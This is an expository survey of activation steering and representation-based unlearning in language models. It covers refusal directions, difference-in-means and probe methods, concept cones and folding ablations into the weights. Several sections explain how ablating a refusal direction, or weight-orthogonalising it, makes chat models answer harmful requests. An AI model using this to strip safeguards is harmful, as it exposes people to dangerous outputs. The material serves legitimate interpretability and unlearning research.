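# Unlearning and steering language models by adding or removing a single activation direction

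## Activations, directions and the aim of unlearning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Shifting the activations along a single well-chosen direction can make the model's writing more or less truthful, make it more cheerful, or change the language it is in. Researchers call this steering. Unlearning aims to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping the rest. One family of methods combines the two by training a model so that its activations shift whenever it processes text on the unwanted topic.

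Three of these methods matter most here. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), and *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added RAd and RAb (Representational Addition and Representational Ablation). All three change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computations, through ordinary gradient-based training. This means repeatedly calculating which small change to each weight would reduce some error, then making that change. People often call such methods "representation-based" because researchers measure the error in the model's activations rather than in its output text.

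### From text to vectors

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. This vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each token's running vector as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any point, the stream is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far.

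Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP part (a small network of its own) then works on each token separately. Adapting the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and writing x_i^(l) for the activation of token i at the start of layer l:

y_i = x_i^(l) + Attn(x_1^(l), …, x_i^(l))

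x_i^(l+1) = y_i + MLP(y_i)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

This additive design makes the stream easy to edit. If someone inserts a vector at layer 7, it stays in the stream for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The design also explains why researchers talk about directions rather than individual entries of the vector. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A concept could therefore lie along any direction, and there is no special reason to expect entry number 512 to represent one.

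### The arithmetic of a direction

A direction is a vector r of length 1, also called a unit vector. The component of an activation x along r is the dot product x·r, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the projection of x onto r, the part of x that lies along r.

As a two-dimensional example, let x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of x along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection of x onto r is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is zero. Adding 3r to x instead gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the component along r from 2 to 5. Both operations leave the part of x at right angles to r unchanged.

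These are the two basic edits, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives them in the form that most of the field uses:

activation addition: x′ = x + c·r

directional ablation: x′ = x − (x·r)r

Here c is the steering coefficient, which sets how far the activation moves. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of its component along r. Ablation shifts each activation just enough to make that component zero, so an activation that has no component along r does not move.

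Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, which is not true in two dimensions. Dang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, in 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one is between −0.05 and 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time. A random direction will therefore almost never resemble the direction for a particular concept.

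### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic would be of little use for steering if directions had no meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is the unproven idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people have meant at least three things by it.

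The claim that language models represent concepts linearly can mean three things. The first is that a concept is a one-dimensional subspace, or line. For example, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", and so do the differences between all similar pairs. The second is that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, can read off the concept, such as the probability that the next word will be French. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes one concept and leaves others alone, so that the output switches from English to French but still refers to a king.

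A direction that passes one of these tests may not pass the others. Park and colleagues give the example of training data in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then partly detect whether text is about men.

They prove that the three senses fit together, but only under a particular inner product, meaning a rule for computing components and angles. This inner product puts any two concepts that can vary independently at right angles, which the ordinary dot product may not do. Training constrains only the probabilities that the model outputs, so one can stretch the space in one place and compensate in another, changing the dot products between concept vectors without changing any prediction. "The component of x along r" therefore depends partly on a choice of inner product that the model's predictions don't determine. RAb and run-time ablation both use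 the ordinary dot product, and the justification for using it is that it works. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes on similar grounds that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ over which representations count as the same.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong version looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and numbers in a spiral when they do two-digit addition. The weak version is hard to test, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify one model, one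 layer, one feature and one dataset.

Whether linear probes find a feature can depend on how the feature is described. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers, which showed that the model represented the board linearly. Probes for whether the piece was black or white reached only 62–75%, which on its own would look like evidence against a linear representation.

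The survey raises two further problems for editing. First, the proofs by Park and colleagues, and others like them, cover only the last layer, whereas probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle of the network. Nobody has a good explanation for this. RAd and RAb operate at an intermediate layer, which the proofs don't cover. Second, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it.

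Unlearning does not require a direction for virology, and there may not be one, since even single facts don't reliably have a linear form. Lee and colleagues cite work in which relations that appear often in the training data, such as country and capital, were linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, were not. RMU pushes activations toward a random vector, and RAd pushes them toward the direction for some other concept, such as truthfulness. Neither direction represents the knowledge to be removed. Dang and colleagues need the hypothesis for a separate prediction, that the unlearned model will also become, say, more truthful.

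### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) restates the original definition of unlearning. The definition divides a model's training data into a forget set, which is the data to remove, and a retain set, which is the rest. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. An unlearning algorithm tries to approximate that model without retraining from scratch.

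Retraining a large language model for every removal request is prohibitively expensive, because it repeats the most costly step in producing the model. Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's training data, so they cannot build the retrained model even once for comparison. Qiu and colleagues settle for a looser goal, in which the model no longer memorises the content of the forget set and preserves everything else.

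Hazardous knowledge fits the definition even less well, because someone who wants a model to lose a whole area of knowledge cannot list every document that contributed to it. The forget sets that Li and colleagues built are only samples of an area, such as biology papers from the PubMed database and passages on cybersecurity topics from the code-hosting site GitHub. They are used in the hope that forgetting will generalise from these texts to the rest. The retain set is Wikitext, a general corpus of Wikipedia articles, rather than everything outside the hazardous area. Li and colleagues had also collected retain texts close to the hazardous subjects, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different in content, so that the model did not relearn what it was losing. But training on Wikitext gives the model very little information about where dangerous virology ends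 and ordinary virology begins.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α_f · L_forget + α_r · L_retain

The forget term is large while the model still handles the forget texts as it used to. The retain term grows when the model starts to handle the retain texts differently. The experimenter chooses the weights α_f and α_r, which set how much each term counts relative to the other.

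### What WMDP and MMLU contain

Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers rely on test scores. Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, to measure the knowledge that unlearning should remove. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The test is a proxy because a public list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Unlearning experiments generally use only the biology and cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of theirs because they were unsure that the benefit of unlearning it would justify the damage to general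 ability.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, and after unlearning a lower score is better until it reaches that level. Small differences near 25% mean little, because a model that guesses on 1,273 questions will score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of runs. Zephyr-7B, an open model that many of these experiments use, starts at 63.7% on biology but only 44.0% on cyber, so it has much less measurable cyber knowledge to remove.

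A model scores a point when it gives the correct letter a higher probability than any of the other three. This tests the model's outputs, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal.

MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) is the usual test of the knowledge that should stay. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. Chance is again 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would reach about 90%.

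I would not put much weight on the MMLU average as a measure of collateral damage.

The overall MMLU score can hide damage to one subject because it averages so many. If each subject counted equally, a model could lose 30 points in virology and its overall score would fall by about half a point. Errors in the questions also make some subject scores unreliable. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed. Virology is one of the subjects closest to WMDP's biology questions, so MMLU is least reliable in one of the subjects where unlearning is most likely to do unintended harm.

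### Three places to make the edit

An edit along a direction can change the model's activations while it runs, or change its weights through a formula or training.

A few lines of code can change the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so deleting the code restores the original model. Arditi and colleagues show that one can also use a formula to write a run-time ablation into the weights, without gradient training, and get a model equivalent to the one ablated at run time.

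In their basic form, both of these edits treat all text alike. An ablation applies to a soup recipe as well as to a question about viruses. Training can make the edit depend on the text, because the forget term rewards changes to the activations on one set of documents and the retain term penalizes changes on another. The change is stored in the weights, so no extra code needs to run after training.

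Qiu and colleagues sort unlearning losses by where the comparison takes place. Text-based losses raise or lower the probability of particular passages. The standard example is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training objective on the forget set. Distribution-based losses compare the model's next-token probability distribution with a reference distribution. Activation-based losses, which include RMU, RAd and RAb, compare vectors in the hidden layers with a target. In RAd, the target for a forget text is the original model's activation plus c times the concept vector, and the loss is the squared distance from that target. Training then uses the gradient of this loss to update the weights, as it would with a loss on the output.

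## Finding the direction for a concept

Steering, RAd and RAb all need a concept vector. Researchers nearly always find one by collecting two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, recording the model's activations on both, calculating a direction that separates the two sets of activations, and testing it on held-out prompts. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Contrasting prompts

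Ideally, the two sets differ only in the concept, which is easy to arrange for some concepts. To find a direction for French, Dang and colleagues gave the model the same unfinished English sentences twice, once with a request to finish them and once with a request to answer in French. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and contrasted questions followed by true answers with questions followed by false ones. For refusal, they contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. Those two sets also differ in subject matter and wording, and the calculated direction includes every average difference between them.

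*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures how much this matters. The usual direction comes from contrasting harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, which differ in both harm and refusal. Models also refuse some harmless requests by mistake, and contrasting these with answered harmless requests removes harm from the comparison. If the usual direction tracked only refusal, this contrast would give nearly the same direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity of the two directions (the dot product of their unit vectors) was only about 0.10, so they were close to perpendicular. Directions from mistaken refusals are noisier, but repeated estimates of them still had an average similarity of 0.77 to one another, so noise cannot explain the gap. Contrasting refused with answered harmful requests gave a direction with a similarity of 0.47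 to the usual one.

The "refusal direction" therefore seems to be partly a direction for harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and use the name only to describe what the direction does.

### Layer and token position

A prompt produces one activation for each token at each layer, so researchers have to choose which ones to use. Arditi and colleagues use the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. By that point, the model has processed the whole request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions. Across their 13 models, the directions they chose came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through the network.

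Dang and colleagues instead average the MLP's output at layer 7 over all the tokens in the prompt. They chose this layer because Li and colleagues had used it for RMU, but it may not be a good layer for finding a truthfulness direction.

Training Zephyr-7B with RAd to add the truth direction raised its multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores by an average of 6.6 points at layer 7, 2.6 at layer 15 and 0.3 at layer 30. Each run took the direction from the same layer it edited, so the weaker results could mean that later layers represent truthfulness less clearly, or just that an edit at layer 30 of 32 leaves almost no later computation for it to affect.

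### Difference in means and probes

The simplest estimate is the difference in means. Let m⁺ be the average activation on the prompts with the concept and m⁻ the average on the prompts without it. Then:

d = m⁺ − m⁻

r = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so r has length 1. The length of d is the distance between the two averages. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues add d rather than r, which moves a typical harmless activation to about where a typical harmful one lies. Swapping the two sets reverses the direction, so flipping the sign of a vector from negative to positive sentiment gives one from positive to negative.

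Dang and colleagues mostly use a logistic-regression probe. This is a classifier that estimates the probability that an activation x came from a prompt with the concept:

P(concept | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels most probable. The concept vector is w divided by its length, and b is discarded.

The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose that activations have two independent, normally distributed entries, and that the averages of the two sets differ by 2 in each entry. Within each set, the first entry has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 4. The difference in means treats the entries alike and gives r ≈ (0.71, 0.71). The probe gives about (1.00, 0.06), because the second entry varies too much to help much in telling the sets apart. The probe is therefore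 better at recognising the concept, but it isn't obviously better for steering, since moving an activation from the middle of one set to the middle of the other takes an equal shift in both entries.

### Checking the direction on held-out prompts

The easiest check is to measure the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. Intervening on the direction is a stronger test, because accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

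Arditi and colleagues test each candidate by intervening. They calculate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then try them on 32 more of each. To avoid generating thousands of full replies, they look only at the probability that the reply starts with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They convert this into log-odds, which are above zero when a refusal is more likely than not. A candidate has to satisfy three conditions:

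- Adding it must bring the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero.
- Ablating it must barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The limit is a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, of 0.1.
- It must come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the end of the network, a direction might work merely by stopping the model from writing "I".

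Among the candidates that remain, they choose the one whose ablation most reduces refusal of the harmful prompts.

Slightly stricter conditions would have excluded the directions selected for Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 13B. The Llama-3 70B direction scored only 0.126 on the first condition, compared with 6.851 for Gemma 7B, and the Llama-2 13B direction had a divergence of 0.092, close to the limit set by the second condition. Arditi and colleagues say that their procedure relies on several heuristics. They offer it as proof that such directions exist and leave open how best to find them.

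The selection step matters a lot. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates were unusable because their side effects were too large.

### Does a more accurate probe give a stronger direction?

Dang and colleagues compared four ways of finding a truth direction in Zephyr-7B. Besides difference in means and logistic regression, they tried ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to the labels while penalising large weights, and K-means, which groups activations by closeness without using labels. They also varied the amount of data used to fit the probes, from 3% to 90% of their development set, which was half of TruthfulQA. For each direction, they then trained one model to add it (RAd) and another to subtract along it (RAb).

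The table gives the resulting changes in TruthfulQA scores, in points relative to the original model. "Written" is the average of four measures of word overlap with reference answers, and "choice" is the average of two multiple-choice scores.

| Direction | Probe accuracy | RAd, written | RAd, choice | RAb, written | RAb, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | – | +4.5 | +5.2 | −0.8 | −7.9 |
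| Ridge regression | 72.2% | +7.4 | +2.5 | −0.1 | −7.2 |
| Logistic regression | 71.3% | +5.3 | +6.6 | −4.4 | −14.0 |
| K-means | 56.0% | +2.8 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −11.2 |
| 3% of the data | 56.3% | +10.6 | +3.2 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| 15% of the data | 69.8% | +8.1 | +5.2 | −3.5 | −14.7 |
| 30% of the data | 70.0% | +5.0 | +7.5 | −2.1 | −13.2 |
| 60% of the data | 72.0% | +0.7 | +3.2 | −5.5 | −11.8 |
| 90% of the data | 71.3% | +11.4 | +5.6 | −5.7 | −13.1 |

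Dang and colleagues conclude that more accurate probes shift behaviour more, but their results only partly support this. K-means, the least accurate of the four methods, has the smallest effect with RAd, but with RAb it lowers truthfulness more than ridge regression or difference in means does. Some of that drop is probably general damage, because the K-means model's MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 45.3%, while the ridge model's fell only to 54.0%. Ridge and logistic regression are almost equally accurate, yet ridge has the larger effect on written answers under RAd and logistic regression has the larger effect on multiple choice.

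The results are even less consistent across sample sizes. Probe accuracy and the effect of RAb on multiple choice both level off once the probe has 15% of the data, which supports the claim that a few examples are enough. But adding the direction from the probe fitted to 3% of the data improved written answers by 10.6 points, although that probe was little better than chance. The direction from the most accurate of these probes, fitted to 60%, improved them by only 0.7 points.

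Noise is the most likely explanation. The logistic-regression probe in the first comparison and the 90% probe in the second have the same accuracy, 71.3%, but their effects on written answers are +5.3 and +11.4. If two such similar directions can differ by six points, most of the differences in that column mean little. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and Dang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. The table supports only the conclusion that several methods find usable truth directions and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will work.

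The evidence on sample size is better for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions from 32 prompts per set with one from about 20,000 prompts in total. The average cosine similarity over 100 random draws was 0.96. Changing the dataset mattered far more than adding prompts. The average similarity to a direction from a different benchmark, XSTest, was 0.70.

### Whether one direction is enough

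More than one direction may pass these checks. Refusal is the best-studied case. In each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it led the model to answer harmful requests, and adding it led the model to refuse harmless ones. They call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but several different directions could have both properties. If refusal depends on a series of computations, disrupting any one of them would prevent it.

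Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions by training them. They start with a random vector r and improve it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss has three parts:

L = λ_abl · L_abl + λ_add · L_add + λ_ret · L_ret

L_abl is small if the model answers harmful requests when r is ablated from its activations. L_add is small if adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. L_ret is small if ablating r leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged. The λs set the relative weight of each term.

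This search directly optimises a direction for the criteria that Arditi and colleagues used only to choose among candidates, and it finds directions with smaller side effects. For example, ablating a refusal direction tends to lower TruthfulQA scores. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7%.

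They then trained whole regions of activation space, which they call concept cones. An N-dimensional cone has N unit vectors b_1, …, b_N at right angles to one another, and contains every combination

a_1·b_1 + … + a_N·b_N

in which no coefficient a_i is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane. Negative coefficients are not allowed because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others. The training loss covers the vectors b_i and random samples from between them, so that every direction in the cone should control refusal.

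To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and measured how often ablating each one got the model to comply with harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, success stopped improving at four dimensions.

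This is consistent with the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, whose direction works as they reported. But it contradicts the stronger reading of their title, that refusal occupies a single line in activation space.

Directions at right angles to each other aren't necessarily independent, however. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means one, then ablated each in turn. At the ablated layer, removing one direction cannot change the component along the other, because they are at right angles. That component still shrank in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. Two such directions might therefore act on the same mechanism.

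They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. With an extra loss term to enforce this, they still found several refusal directions, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together worked better, and ablating four or more beat ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

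That is good evidence for more than one mechanism. But all the directions were trained on the same target answers, which came from a model with its difference-in-means direction ablated, so the search may have favoured variations on that direction. Gradient descent can also find directions that the model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text can suppress one of the independent directions, but the text was a string of tokens they had optimised for that purpose. It is still unclear whether the model uses these directions on ordinary prompts.

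The number of directions for a concept matters more when removing the concept than when adding it. One working direction is enough to add refusal, even if others exist, but ablating only that direction may still let the model refuse through the others.

### Different kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests. Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, require abilities they lack, or treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses difference in means to find a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refused requests, including several kinds of harmful request.

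In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for refusing hate speech and for refusing to help with crimes were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for general safety refusals and for refusals of incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.13. Most pairs fell between these values, and the directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that were unclear or impossible. Estimates of the same category from different prompts had average similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99, so the differences between categories are real. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either. When a language model sorted the prompts into 18 topics, politics and law, for instance, appeared in all 11 categories.

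These results fit with concept cones quite well. Of the 55 pairs of directions, 54 have a positive similarity, as they would if all the directions lay inside one cone. A looser arrangement could produce the same pattern, so this is only a consistency check. When the researchers added the directions at high strength, nearly all of them made the models refuse almost everything, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. The 11 categories also share many sparse-autoencoder features, which are a finer breakdown of the activations.

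The ablation results are harder to interpret. In Gemma-2-9B, ten of the 11 directions each removed no more than 4% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts. The paper contrasts this with 81.1% for a direction it describes as drawing evenly on all 11 categories, and infers that the categories have a common core. But according to its appendices, the 81.1% came from a different method, which favours short questions that the model refuses bluntly, and was the best result from five random draws. Directions that did draw evenly on the categories removed 45.8% of refusals on average.

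Ablating one of two directions from WildGuardMix, a dataset of safety prompts, removed 75.8% of refusals, while ablating the other removed 1.8%. Both directions used 32 prompts per set, but the researchers filtered the prompts differently. Because the choice of prompts within one category can change the result this much, a direction's failure under ablation is weak evidence about whether its category has a separate mechanism. Arditi and colleagues may have avoided this problem by picking the best of many layers and token positions for each direction, whereas the later experiments used one layer and position per model.

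A better test is to apply one effective direction to both clusters. In Gemma-2-9B, the effective WildGuardMix direction removed 95.7% of refusals on safety and policy grounds but only 25.0% of refusals of unclear or impossible requests. The gap was much smaller in Qwen-7B (92.4% and 75.7%) and Llama-3 8B (64.5% and 53.3%). Gemma seems to have a largely separate mechanism for refusing requests it can't fulfil, while the other two seem to rely more on the mechanism that also drives their safety refusals. So the 2026 results mostly limit the scope of the single-direction finding, since one direction can account for most of a model's safety refusals without accounting for all its other refusals.

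### Where zero lies

*Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) describes a problem that occurs even if a concept has only one direction. Directional ablation sets an activation's component along that direction, r, to zero, which assumes that zero means the concept is absent. Nothing in the model's training guarantees this. Typical activations can be far from the zero vector, and activations on text without the concept may have a large component along r.

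Suppose the average component along a refusal direction is 6 on prompts the model refuses and 4 on prompts it answers. Ablation would change an activation's component from 5 to 0, which is well below the average for prompts the model answers and possibly outside the range that later layers can handle.

On the affine view, a concept needs a reference point as well as a direction. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.) Marshall and colleagues use the average activation without the concept, m⁻, as the reference:

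x′ = x − (x·r)r + (m⁻·r)r + α·d

The first subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term adds back the component that activations normally have when the concept is absent, and the last adds α times the difference in means. In the example, α = 0 sets the component to 4 and α = 1 sets it to 6, regardless of its original value. With plain activation addition, the resulting component depends on its original value.

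Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than plain addition. The clearest evidence for using a reference point came from a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, unlike the transformers in the other studies. Ordinary ablation reduced its output to strings of digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit with α = 0 produced readable text.

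One model is weak evidence that ablation needs correcting in general, especially since ablation worked on all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' transformers. The two results are compatible if the normal component happens to be close to zero in those transformers but not in RWKV. Marshall and colleagues' inspection of the activations supports this explanation, as they found that ablation was too strong an intervention in RWKV but not in Llama 2. Their reference point is also imperfect. In Llama-3 8B, the most reliable settings were about −0.5 and 1.5, rather than the 0 and 1 that the theory predicts.

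The affine view is compatible with one refusal direction or many, because each could have its own reference point. It also shows that the usual recipe discards the probe's constant term. A logistic-regression probe draws its boundary where w·x + b = 0, and b determines how far that boundary is from the zero vector. Dang and colleagues keep only the normalised weights, so RAb, like ordinary ablation, measures the component it subtracts relative to the zero vector.

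## Adding or removing a direction while the model runs

Once researchers have a direction, they can add or remove it while the model runs, without further training. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They recorded a model's activations on the words "Love" and "Hate", took the difference, and added it while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love.

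Adding or removing a direction while a model runs can change the model's tone, its topic and whether it refuses. This works much less well for unlearning, because it makes the same edit on every input.

### A worked example

As a reminder, the two edits are:

activation addition: x′ = x + c·r

directional ablation: x′ = x − (r·x)r

Suppose that a token's activation is h = (2, 1, 2) and that the direction is r = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of h along r is:

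r·h = 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2

The projection of h onto r is therefore 2.2r = (0, 1.32, 1.76). Ablation subtracts it:

(2, 1, 2) − (0, 1.32, 1.76) = (2, −0.32, 0.24)

Addition with a steering coefficient of c = 3 gives:

(2, 1, 2) + (0, 1.8, 2.4) = (2, 2.8, 4.4)

The component along r is 0 after ablation and 5.2 after addition. Ablating again would change nothing, but adding again would raise the component to 8.2.

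Ablation shortens h from a length of 3 to about 2.04, and addition lengthens it to about 5.59. Most models rescale each activation to a standard length before attention or the MLP uses it, so after a large addition, the added vector makes up more of the rescaled activation and the rest shrinks. In the example, addition doesn't change the first entry, but that entry falls from 67% of the vector's length to 36%.

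That is one likely reason strong steering makes a model's writing worse. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that large coefficients lowered the quality of open-ended answers, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they kept the coefficients within a modest range.

A coefficient that is modest for one model can be large for another, because its effect depends on the typical size of the activations the direction is added to. With directions of length 1, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses c = 100 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but only c = 2.5 at layer 16 of Llama-3 8B.

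### One layer or every layer

Researchers usually add a direction at only one layer, because the residual stream carries it to all later layers. Adding 3r at each of 32 layers would build up to 96r by the end, unless some layers cancelled part of it.

The choice of layer matters a lot. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, using 50 held-out multiple-choice questions for each of seven behaviours. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, with similar peaks for all seven behaviours. Marshall and colleagues also got the best results near the middle of the network, and report that intervening at a badly chosen layer either had no effect or produced nonsense.

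Sometimes an early layer works better than a middle one. Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL write about weddings by adding a wedding vector at different layers. The vector worked even at the first layer, and it worked best at layer 6 of 48, where more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. A model may need less processing to represent a topic than a behaviour such as sycophancy, but the studies also used different models and different ways of adding the vector.

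Ablation at one layer clears the component along r at that point, but later layers can write along r again because they still receive the rest of the activation. Addition does not have this weakness. In the worked example, ablation leaves (2, −0.32, 0.24). If the next layer adds (0, 1, 1), the component along r rises from 0 to 1.4.

Arditi and colleagues therefore ablate the direction r at every layer and every token, both at the start of the layer and between its attention and MLP parts. The effect doesn't build up as it would with repeated addition, because each ablation removes only what the model has written along r since the last one.

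Some researchers still edit at only one layer. Marshall and colleagues applied their affine version of ablation at a single layer, to all tokens, to block any information that earlier layers had written along r. This doesn't stop later layers from computing that information again.

Researchers also choose which tokens to edit. Turner and colleagues add a vector at selected positions in the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues at every token after the user's prompt, and Arditi and colleagues at every token.

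### Writing the edit into the weights

The ablation can also be built into the model's weights, which avoids extra code at run time. This works because ablation is linear, so ablating a sum of vectors is the same as ablating each vector and then adding the results.

For example, suppose that h = (2, 1, 2) is the sum of what two parts of the model wrote to the stream, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their components along r are 0.8 and 1.4. Ablating each one separately gives:

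(2, 0, 1) − 0.8r = (2, −0.48, 0.36)

(0, 1, 1) − 1.4r = (0, 0.16, −0.12)

These add up to (2, −0.32, 0.24), the same vector as before. One can therefore change each part of the model so that it never writes along r, instead of removing the component along r from the stream after every step.

Attention and the MLP both finish by multiplying some intermediate vector a by a matrix of weights W, and then adding the result, Wa, to the stream. Ablation is also multiplication by a matrix:

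P = I − r rᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and r rᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is r_i × r_j. Multiplying x by P gives x − (r·x)r. The order of grouping doesn't matter in matrix multiplication, so:

P(Wa) = (PW)a

One can therefore calculate PW once and store it in place of W. One must also do this for the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector and for any constant vectors the model adds to the stream.

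To see that the result is exactly equivalent, compare a model ablated at run time with one whose weights have been replaced. Their starting vectors are the same. Whenever both models enter a step with the same stream x, they also compute the same intermediate vector a. The run-time version adds Wa and then ablates:

P(x + Wa) = Px + PWa = x + PWa

The last equality holds because x has already been ablated, so multiplying it by P again doesn't change it. The model with new weights adds PWa to x, which gives the same vector. The two streams therefore stay equal through every step, so the models give identical outputs on every input. Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence.

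Editing the weights is equivalent to ablating the direction at run time only if the direction is ablated at every layer. A run-time edit at layer 20 alone does not affect earlier layers. Replacing the output matrices of the first 19 layers would also remove the component at layer 20, but it would change what those 19 layers read from one another.

Addition is even easier to store in the model's parameters. Adding c·r to every token's activation after a given layer has the same effect as adding c·r to the output bias of that layer's MLP. Some models lack this bias and would need one added. Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as acting like "virtual bias terms".

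Making an edit permanent thus does not make it selective. Both edits can become permanent changes to the weights without any training, and both will still apply to every text the model processes.

### Making a model refuse

Refusal is the clearest example of how much adding a single direction can change a model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues gave each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests. The unedited models typically answered, but they began to refuse when the researchers added the refusal direction at one layer.

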